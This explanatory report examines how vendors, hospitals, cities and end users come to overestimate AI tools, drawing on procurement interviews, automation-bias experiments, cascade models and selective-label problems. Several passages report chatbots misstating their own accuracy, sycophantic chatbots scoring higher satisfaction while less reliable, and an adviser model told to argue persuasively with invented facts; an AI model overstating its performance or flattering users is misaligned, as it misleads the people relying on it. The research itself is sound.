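In an invented example, 100 hospitals are considering the same tool. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool is bad, and a bad tool would cost the hospital $200,000. A reliable test is therefore worth $40,000 to each hospital. The test costs $60,000, so a hospital that bought its own would lose $20,000 on average, and none of them buys one. Yet a single test shared by all 100 would be worth $4 million.

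If the hospitals split the bill equally, the shared test would cost each of them $600. But a hospital can refuse to pay and still read the results, and if enough hospitals wait for others to pay, the test never happens. A vendor could easily afford the test, but it has reasons to choose conditions that flatter its product, which is the problem buyers were trying to avoid.

The $4 million estimate also depends on a shared test being as useful to each hospital as a local one. The same tool can do well in one hospital and badly in another, as Epic's Deterioration Index did. If the shared test is worth only a quarter as much to each hospital as a local one, its total value falls to $1 million, still far more than it costs. But a local test afterwards would add at most $30,000 of value and cost $60,000, so each hospital would still skip it and could miss a fault that appears only on its own wards.

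Shared tests do exist. Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360 Pulse, reports that Stanford's Daniel Ho thinks NIST's tests of facial recognition software have kept vendors more honest, but that an equivalent for law would need a lot of resources. The librarians at the 2025 meeting thought the most rigorous attempt so far was a VALS study that used real tasks from several law firms to compare AI tools with contract lawyers on seven kinds of work. Three law firm librarians had also run their own, much smaller comparison of three research platforms.

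### Champions and sunk costs

New tools often have a champion, an employee who proposes the purchase and then helps judge the pilot. A champion whose reputation depends on the project has a reason to see success in ambiguous results. This bias is plausible, but there is little direct evidence on how often it changes the verdict. The interviews with city employees give some evidence on whether a sceptic can stop a purchase. Rebecca, an IT director in a city that required an AI review, turned down a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

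Formal tenders involve more people in the decision. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal and then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. But their criteria included the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team, and buyers can learn little from a good demonstration about how often a product fails. These cities acquired most of their AI without a formal tender, through routes such as free subscriptions, donations and purchases small enough for an employee to put on a government card.

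Sunk costs are money and effort already spent, which should not affect the decision to continue but often do. John Muir Health in California kept several AI pilots that had fallen short of projections or attracted few users. Its chief medical information officer, Priti Patel, told Becker's that the vendors were improving their products in response to feedback, and that the projects had provided valuable insights. An outsider cannot tell whether the organisation was reluctant to write off its investment or was sensibly giving the products time to improve. Payments still due under a contract are different, because the buyer saves them only if it can cancel. Cities that hesitate to break a contract may have calculated that they would not save enough by leaving.

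### Harm to other people

An AI system's failures often harm patients or job applicants rather than the organisation that bought it. Suppose a bad tool in the invented example would also do $150,000 of harm to each hospital's patients, and the hospital would not have to pay for any of it. A test would then be worth 20% of $350,000, or $70,000, to the hospital and its patients together. That is more than the test's $60,000 cost, but a hospital that counted only its own losses would still not test.

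In 2024, 56.9% of hospitals evaluated bias, compared with 70.7% that evaluated accuracy. This is weak evidence that hospitals pay less attention to harm that falls on particular groups of patients, because bias is also harder to measure. A hospital needs enough patients in each group and reliable records of who belongs to which. Organisations also bear some of the harm through lawsuits and lost reputation. One city's procurement specialist described negotiating over whether the vendor would cover the city if someone sued it for bias. A city that gets such a promise has less financial reason to look for bias.

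### What contracts let buyers test and publish

The cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Three employees discovered the harm only after deployment and regretted how they had negotiated a contract. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Buyers can ask for better terms. Foley & Lardner's *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors* advises them to include measurable performance standards, an acceptance testing period and a right to terminate if the product falls short. The GovAI Coalition, a group of local governments, offers a template that requires vendors to let customers monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities planned to adopt only parts of the coalition's templates. Such terms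 rarely reach piggybacked contracts or small purchases, where the city tends to accept the vendor's terms.

A buyer that does test may also want to warn others, and US law partly protects such warnings in healthcare. A federal rule targets "gag clauses" in developers' contracts, according to a fact sheet from ONC (2022), the federal office that oversees health records technology. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, a developer of certified health software may not restrict communication about the product's usability, and ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* lists security and users' experiences among the other protected subjects. The rule is a condition of certification, so it does not bind a company that sells an AI tool but has no certified product. It also does not require hospitals to publish their results, and a hospital that has paid $60,000 for a test gains little by giving the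 findings away.

### When buying on trust is reasonable

Buying without a test can be the right decision if the buyer can back out cheaply. If each hospital in the example could cancel a bad tool after a month and lose only $20,000, a test beforehand would be worth $4,000, and the hospital would do better to try the product.

Some organisations drop AI tools after buying them. FMOL Health in Louisiana found a billing tool far more complex to install than the vendor had said, and ended the contract before the tool went live. City of Hope in California stopped using a commercial product for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, and built its own. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it recommended urgent or emergency care when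 more suitable options were available. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) also lists the AI cameras that Renown, another health system, had used to watch for falls.

These cases show that organisations can lose faith in a tool after buying it. They come from executives who were willing to discuss their mistakes with a trade publication, so they can't show how often disappointed buyers keep a product. Buyers also have to notice a problem before they cancel. Difficult installation, privacy risks and a lack of users are fairly easy to see, and of the three tools described in detail, only Baptist Health's assistant clearly gave poor answers. A hospital can see from usage logs that patients are ignoring an assistant, but it learns that its software missed a patient with sepsis only if someone compares that patient's record with the alerts.

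## How users come to trust a tool too much

End users often never find out whether a tool's output was right. A doctor who accepts a suggested diagnosis may not hear what illness the patient had, and a recruiter cannot see how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Users then have to judge the tool by other signs, such as the accuracy its maker claims or how confident its output sounds. Several of these signs can lead people to rely on a tool more even when it is no more accurate.

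### Automation bias and reasonable deference

Automation bias includes ignoring evidence against an automated suggestion and failing to look for such evidence. It can lead users to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission).

Accepting wrong advice does not by itself show bias. Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a user working alone gets 70% right. If she does not know which questions she is good at, she should follow the tool every time. All her mistakes will then come from following it, but she will make a third as many as she would alone.

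She can do better if she knows how sure she is of each answer. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy and *c* the chance that her own answer is right. If she and the tool disagree, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

chance that the tool is right = *a*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)]

This probability is above 50% only when *a* is greater than *c*, so she should switch only if the tool is more reliable than she is on that question. If she is 95% sure and the tool is 90% reliable, the tool has a 32% chance of being right and she should keep her answer. But if she believes the tool is 99% reliable, the formula gives 84%, and she switches. Her only mistake is overestimating the tool's reliability.

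Experiments rarely distinguish this kind of mistaken belief from a failure to weigh the evidence, because in both cases the researcher sees a person accept a wrong answer.

### Stated accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how people respond to an accuracy figure. In the experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in 40 real speed dates wanted to meet again. For each date, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told that it had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% in an earlier test.

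The figures were all true, because the researchers had built four models with those scores. But all four models made identical predictions on the 40 dates in the experiment. The stated figure still affected how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. A vendor's benchmark score can mislead users in the same way if it comes from cases unlike their own.

Halfway through, all participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far, and its stated accuracy then mattered less. In a follow-up experiment where the model had been right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards. Paying some participants a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no significant difference, but the stakes were much lower than in diagnosing a patient.

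Explaining an AI system's accuracy better may not be enough to change people's behaviour. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily improve how they relied on it.

### Confident wording and long explanations

Chatbots rarely give an accuracy figure with each answer, so users judge accuracy from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from three language models were to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers.

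People also struggled to tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. They rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one about 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which people did not see, separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

The overestimation may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to easier questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling good answers from bad.

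Relying on the models was still sensible for these participants, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and it was right 39%.

Asking a chatbot how sure it is helps only if its answer reflects how accurate it is. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which people and four chatbots estimated their own scores before and after several tasks. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. Google's Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

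The companies have since replaced those versions. A later comparison, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. These more advanced models were right more often when they expressed certainty, but every model tested was still more confident than the human participants, who overestimated their own accuracy by only 4%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. Hallucination rates for newer models, such as OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, don't measure how confident the wrong answers sounded. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) says the remaining errors are harder to catch because they come in polished language.

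### Agreement with the user and approval by the employer

People also judge a tool by whether it agrees with them. In Lu and Yin (2021), *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, 301 people predicted the outcomes of 30 speed dates with a model's help and were never told whether they or the model were right. The first 20 were dates on which most people felt sure of their answer. The model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of those 20, depending on the group, but it was right 70% of the time in every group.

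All groups saw the same model predictions for the last ten dates, which people found hard to judge. Those whose earlier answers had matched the model's most often were the most likely to switch to its answer, including when it was wrong. They had also come to see the model as more accurate and more competent.

Users can reasonably judge a tool by how often it agrees with them if they are usually right and the tool makes different mistakes. If a user is right 80% of the time and a tool 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, their answers will match on 74% of yes-or-no questions. A tool that copied all the user's mistakes would match her answers every time but be right only 80% of the time. Judging by agreement, she would probably prefer the second tool, although it could never correct her. A recruiter could likewise come to trust biased software because its choices match her own.

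Users also rely on their employer's approval. A cancer nurse in Abu Assab and colleagues' study said they would trust a tool if the hospital vouched for it. Interviews are weaker evidence than experiments, since people may not act as they say they would. Approval is also an imperfect guide, because many hospitals do not test most of the predictive models they use. Employers can also influence whether workers check a tool's output. Axios describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who did not check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

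### Learning from a tool's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether users eventually notice that a tool keeps getting things wrong. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the adviser was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

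The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question the student was unsure about. In the third, they chose the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
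|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to discount the bad adviser, though it still persuaded many who were unsure. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Students in the second experiment rated the consistently wrong adviser as wrong somewhat more often than the consistently right one, but this did not change what they did on the last question.

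Without feedback, the adviser persuaded students from the start, before it had given them a run of good answers, and it stayed persuasive. A conversation was much more persuasive than a one-line hint that gave the same answer with no argument (42% against 17% in the third experiment).

These rates would be a poor guide to ordinary chatbots, because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. Students in the first two experiments also showed some ability to tell true answers from false ones. When the adviser contradicted their answer to the first question, before it had a track record, they accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% of the time if it was false. They had felt confident about those questions, and probably knew enough to catch some of the false arguments.

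### Doctors given wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead professionals too, despite their greater knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

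Training does not remove the risk. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored an average of 14 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

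Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, and neither comparison shows how the doctors would have done alone. Part of the gap in their performance comes from the benefit of good advice. Some doctors would also have made the same mistake without the AI.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who had not seen it.

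Most of the apparent copying might have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points could be automation bias, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors using the assistant included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. This comparison favoured the AI because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

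Doctors and nurses may also act on advice they doubt. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. A hospital that surveyed its staff about trust could therefore underestimate how often they follow bad advice.

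### Distrust of good advice

People can also trust a tool too little. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and others in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though the algorithm outperformed human forecasters. They also cite work by Logg and others in which people preferred advice they believed came from an algorithm.

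These findings are compatible if people's reactions depend on which errors they can see. A false alarm is obvious to the nurse who answers it, but she may never learn of a patient the tool missed. She could come to distrust its alerts and still be too quick to assume a patient is fine when there is no alert.

Experts sometimes ignore advice that would have helped. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors working with and without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group. The nurse study contrasts its results with those of Küper and others, who found that 223 dermatologists mostly trusted their own judgement over AI advice.

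Bias seen in an experiment may also not occur in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant wrong advice to test whether doctors would catch it.

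### When a rise in trust is an error

Trust should rise when a tool improves. If a tool's reliability rises from 80% to 95% and a user's estimate of it rises from 85% to 95%, she trusts the tool more and is no longer overconfident. Increased trust is an error when it moves her estimate further above the tool's actual reliability, as happened when people in Lu and Yin's experiment judged the model by how often it agreed with them. An underconfident user can gain trust for a bad reason and still end up with a more accurate estimate.

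A better tool can also lead people to check less, sometimes less than they should. Suppose a tool makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers and a careful user catches 18 of them. A new version makes only five, but she checks so little that she catches one. Four mistakes get through instead of two, even though she is right that the tool is much better. Whether she should check more depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a mistake does, so four mistakes may be fine if she is using the tool for restaurant recommendations.

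### Remedies at the moment of use

One remedy is to show users how uncertain the system is. Steyvers and colleagues had language models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When people saw only responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, their own confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

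However, their own answers did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not much help someone who has no better one. It would be more useful to a doctor who can order a test or a lawyer who can look up the case.

Wrong confidence labels can cancel most of the benefit of AI advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles alone and then again with advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw correct advice labelled high or wrong advice labelled low, but by only two points when the labels were reversed. They tended to accept wrong answers labelled high and reject correct ones labelled low. A vendor that adds confidence labels therefore needs to test the labels as well as the answers.

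Another idea is to make users decide before they see the advice. Everyone in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment and in the speed-dating experiments did this, so we can't tell from these studies whether it reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since people still switched to wrong answers.

Deciding first also takes more time. If a recruiter needs three minutes to assess an application alone and one minute to review the software's verdict, doing both takes four minutes, and the software no longer saves time. Even without a rule that users decide first, the consultations in Cusacovich and colleagues' study took 10.7% longer with the AI assistant. Deciding first may be worth the time for rare, serious decisions, but an employer that bought a tool to speed up routine work is unlikely to require it.

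In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with an AI's help. Some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some read neither. Students who read the warning about errors picked up less of the AI's bias.

Explanations meant to help users judge a model can have the opposite effect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see how a model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

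Feedback on performance has stronger support. When Lu and Yin repeated their experiment with 466 new participants, they told each participant after the first 20 dates that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Participants then relied on the model according to its accuracy, and its earlier agreement with them no longer had a significant effect. Lu and Yin already knew how every date had turned out, but a hospital or law firm would have to find out which of the tool's answers were right before it could give its staff such a figure.

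## How the three beliefs reinforce one another

Vendors, deployers and users could each overestimate a tool for reasons of their own. An overconfidence loop requires more than that, because each party's belief has to raise or sustain another's. The argument that this happens has five premises:

1. The vendor's claim exceeds the tool's reliability in use.
2. Deployers adopt the tool largely because of that claim and because others have adopted it.
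3. Users take the adoption as a sign that somebody has checked the tool.
4. Usage figures, renewals and satisfied customers go back to the vendor as proof that the tool works.
5. The errors that would correct these beliefs go unseen.

### Which premises the loop needs

A loop can start only if people believe a tool is more reliable than it is. Vendors' claims often exceed a tool's reliability in use, but even an accurate claim can lead to this overconfidence. A hospital may have different patients from those in the vendor's test, or the tool may get worse after the test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, and that doctors can make a model's predictions less accurate by acting on them.

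The evidence that deployers buy on trust is mixed, since most US hospitals with predictive models say they check most of them for accuracy. The loop can also work without buyers imitating each other, as long as adoption looks like better evidence than it is. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 79% of hospitals got predictive tools from the supplier of their records software. A hospital that gets a tool this way hasn't copied other hospitals, but its nurses still see that the hospital has adopted it.

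There is little direct evidence that users take a tool's adoption as a sign that it has been vetted, apart from interviews such as the one with the cancer nurse in Jordan. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may not know how accurate AI tools are. This lack of knowledge would give them a reason to rely on the hospital's judgement, but the warning doesn't show that they do. A smaller loop could also run without users' trust. If a protocol requires nurses to answer every alert, usage will be high whatever they believe, and the vendor can show the usage figures to other buyers.

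The three beliefs form a loop only if customers' confidence also makes vendors more confident. Vendors do use customers in their advertising, as Epic did with Lee Health. It is harder to know whether the vendor's own staff become more confident too. A product team could reasonably take renewals as a good sign, but customers also renew because switching is expensive.

Satisfaction can also be misleading. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the market rewards engagement more than trustworthiness, and that chatbots that tell users what they want to hear get better satisfaction scores while becoming less reliable. The paper offers no data on what vendors believe. But the loop would still close if the vendor's estimate never changed, as long as the usage figures persuaded the next buyer.

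Finally, the errors have to go unnoticed. If people noticed them quickly, the overconfidence would be brief even if the other four premises were all true. The loop therefore depends most on the return of customers' confidence and on errors going unnoticed.

### Double counting

Confidence can grow as it passes from one party to another even if everyone is honest, because people may count the same evidence several times.

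Copying other people does not always involve this mistake. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews a model that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published in 1992. Applied to hospitals, the model has them decide one after another whether to buy a tool. Each runs a small trial and sees what earlier hospitals decided, but not their trial results. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if its own trial went badly, because two good results outweigh one bad one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's purchase, so it faces the same choice and also buys. Every later hospital does the same, in what economists call an information cascade.

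If each trial gives the right verdict with probability *p*, then:

chance that the cascade is right = *p*² ÷ [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

If each trial is right 70% of the time, the hospitals settle on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, no matter how many hospitals there are. The model can explain why many hospitals buy the same bad tool, but not why they feel sure about it. Rational buyers know that later purchases add no information, and fairly modest news can change their minds.

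Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled naive people, who assume that everyone else acts only on their own information. In their example, 100 people in turn choose the same restaurant. A rational observer infers at most two pieces of evidence in its favour, while a naive observer infers 100. If people's choices also reveal how confident they are, the third naive person counts the first person's evidence twice, the fourth counts it four times and the tenth counts it 256 times. In simulations of such a setting, naive people became completely certain of the wrong answer 11% of the time, whereas rational people would eventually have found the right one.

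Even Eyster and Rabin's naive people do not double count evidence that they know everyone shares. So a purchasing committee that knew earlier customers had relied on the vendor's published score would not gain confidence from their purchases. But buyers' reasons don't appear on a customer list. Another difficulty is that people in experiments often copy their predecessors less than they should, as in an analysis of 13 datasets cited by Eyster and Rabin. They reply that people can give others' choices too little weight overall and still give the earliest evidence too much weight relative to the rest.

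Some people double count even when they know about the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to guess the number of items in an imaginary container from four computer-generated estimates. In one round, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the 12 and then its average with each of the other three estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). These participants knew how the computer had produced the numbers and could work out the originals. Anyone who averaged the four numbers as shown would get 9.88.

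Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 meant fully correcting for the overlap and 1 meant ignoring it. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping numbers and 0.05 in the other group. Tripling the payments lowered the first group's median only to 0.65, but in a simpler version of the task it fell to zero. The published version (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports that drawing attention to the shared source had a large effect. A buyer might therefore avoid the mistake if someone pointed out which customers had run their own tests.

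The true number in that round was 10, so participants who ignored the overlap happened to do better. Double counting exaggerates whatever the first piece of evidence suggests, good or bad. With AI tools it probably raises confidence more often than it lowers it, because vendors publish their good results and customer lists leave out hospitals that rejected the product. In Enke (2017), *What You See Is All There Is*, many participants ignored missing evidence of this kind, even though they knew the rule that determined what they saw. Seeing other people's conflicting estimates did not help them, but a hint about the missing evidence corrected most of them.

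Outsiders may not know that several judgements have a common source. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Ten rejections look like ten separate opinions of the applicant, even when every employer used the same vendor.

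### A worked example

Suppose a nurse thinks an alert tool is equally likely to be good or poor. She learns that it passed the vendor's test, which good tools pass 90% of the time and poor ones 50%. The chance that the tool is good rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. Equivalently, the result multiplies the odds by 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5).

Three nearby hospitals then adopt the tool, followed by the nurse's own. All four relied on the vendor's test. If she knows this, her estimate should stay at 64%. If she assumes that each hospital ran a similar test of its own, she multiplies the odds by 1.8 for each adoption. The odds rise to 1.8⁴, or about 10.5 to 1, after the three other hospitals adopt the tool, and to 1.8⁵, or about 19 to 1, after her own does.

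Now someone checks 20 of the tool's answers and finds four errors. Good tools are right 95% of the time and poor ones 80%, so the odds change by a factor of:

(0.95 ÷ 0.80)¹⁶ × (0.05 ÷ 0.20)⁴ ≈ 0.061

The result is about 16 times as likely with a poor tool as with a good one.

| Chance that the tool is good, after each step | Careful nurse | Nurse who double counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 50% | 50% |
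| The tool passes the vendor's test | 64% | 64% |
| Three other hospitals adopt it | 64% | 91% |
| Her own hospital adopts it | 64% | 95% |
| 20 checked answers include four errors | 10% | 54% |

Both nurses saw the same errors, but the second nurse still thinks the tool is more likely good than poor. She expects it to be right about 88% of the time. If the tool is poor, it is right only 80% of the time, so she is overconfident by eight percentage points, while the careful nurse is overconfident by less than two.

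Another 20 answers with four errors would lower the second nurse's estimate to 7%. Double counting delays the correction, but not for long if there is a steady supply of checked answers.

Her assumption about the other hospitals would also be partly right if some of them had run tests. Suppose two-thirds of hospitals test a tool before buying and reject it if it fails, while the rest buy without testing. Each adoption then multiplies the odds by 1.4, so three adoptions should raise her estimate from 64% to 83%. The adoptions are evidence, but weaker evidence than she assumes.

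### Selective labels

Organisations often see outcomes only for the cases they let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) names this difficulty and illustrates it with bail. A court can learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that person.

Hiring has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, the software recommends 100 and the employer hires them all. A year later, 80 are doing well, so the employer concludes that the software is right 80% of the time. But it knows nothing about the other 900:

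| Rejected applicants who would have done well | Share of all 1,000 who would have done well | Value of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 900 | 12.5% | Far better than choosing at random |
| 720 of 900 | 80% | No better than choosing at random |

The employer's records would be identical in both cases. More years of records would not help, because the employer would still not know how the rejected applicants would have done.

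The hidden errors may also harm different people from the visible ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. It had no repayment records for loans that officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the software would have been right to approve them. A lender notices bad loans because it loses money on them, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant.

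Researchers can recover some of the missing information. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can show whether officers classify applicants better with AI assistance than without it. The trial can give only a range of possible scores for the software acting alone, and that range is wider when the software would approve many people whom the officers refused.

Unseen outcomes can also hide a tool's strengths. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) compared recruiters at a large US company with algorithms that chose applicants for interview. Hiring outcomes were available only for people the company had interviewed, so the study estimated the rest from similar applicants. It estimated that the company would eventually hire 32% of the people a standard algorithm selected, compared with 10% of those the recruiters selected. For a second algorithm, which favoured applicants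 whose prospects were more uncertain in order to learn from the results, the estimate was still 27%. An employer confident in such software might be right, even if its own records couldn't prove it.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In medicine, a prediction can affect whether it comes true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model for deciding who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a 9% chance of survival to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors do not offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so these patients die without it. When developers retrain the model on the new records, its estimate falls to 0%. The deaths seem to confirm the prediction, although some of the patients might have survived with ECMO.

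A model's accuracy score can rise because the model does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) offers an example in which a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

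Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all of them received radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 20 survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more, even though 20 more patients die within six months.

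Successful treatment can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. If doctors respond to a warning of dangerously low blood pressure and prevent the drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues note that models with the most successful interventions may seem the least accurate. Staff might then lose confidence in a tool that works, the opposite of the loop's expected effect.

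Monitoring a model's AUROC after launch is therefore not enough to show whether the model helps patients. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, the same rise in AUROC can mean benefit or harm, depending on whom doctors treated before the launch and whom they treat now. Stable accuracy is not necessarily a good sign either, because if the model's probabilities match the outcomes equally well before and after launch, using it has not changed anyone's outcome.

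### Answer keys that depend on the tool or its users

Counting a tool's errors requires knowing the right answers, which may come from people who have seen the tool's output. Suppose software misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, and doctors accept half of those mistakes but make none of their own. An audit that treats the doctors' final reports as correct will find only 50 errors and score the software at 95% instead of 90%. The software's score rises as doctors trust it more. Similarly, a sepsis model can be overrated if it mainly flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

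In hiring, an algorithm may be judged against the employer's own past decisions. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes an algorithm that predicts whether an applicant is qualified from one that predicts whether the firm would accept that person. A firm that lacks data on qualification may settle for the second kind, which can then score well by reproducing the recruiters' mistakes. Li and colleagues also measured quality mainly by whether the company hired the applicant. But they had job ratings and promotions for a small group of employees, and these too appeared to favour the algorithms over a model that imitated recruiters. So in that case the algorithms' advantage probably didn't come only from using hiring decisions to measure quality.

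Collecting more data of the same kind will not reveal biased labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that researchers cannot detect them from observational data alone, and usually need to consult experts or run a dedicated study. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that the makers of a dataset explain how they produced its labels and flag those that depended on individual discretion. An auditor could then at least see whether the tool had influenced the labels.

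### Errors that nobody reports

Users notice some errors and tell nobody. A nurse who realises that an alert is wrong may dismiss it and move on, leaving the hospital with no record that it was wrong. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that the US has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, whereas aviation and medicines have long had reporting systems. They add that vendors have a reason to keep quiet, because documenting a product's weaknesses gives competitors and potential plaintiffs material to use against them.

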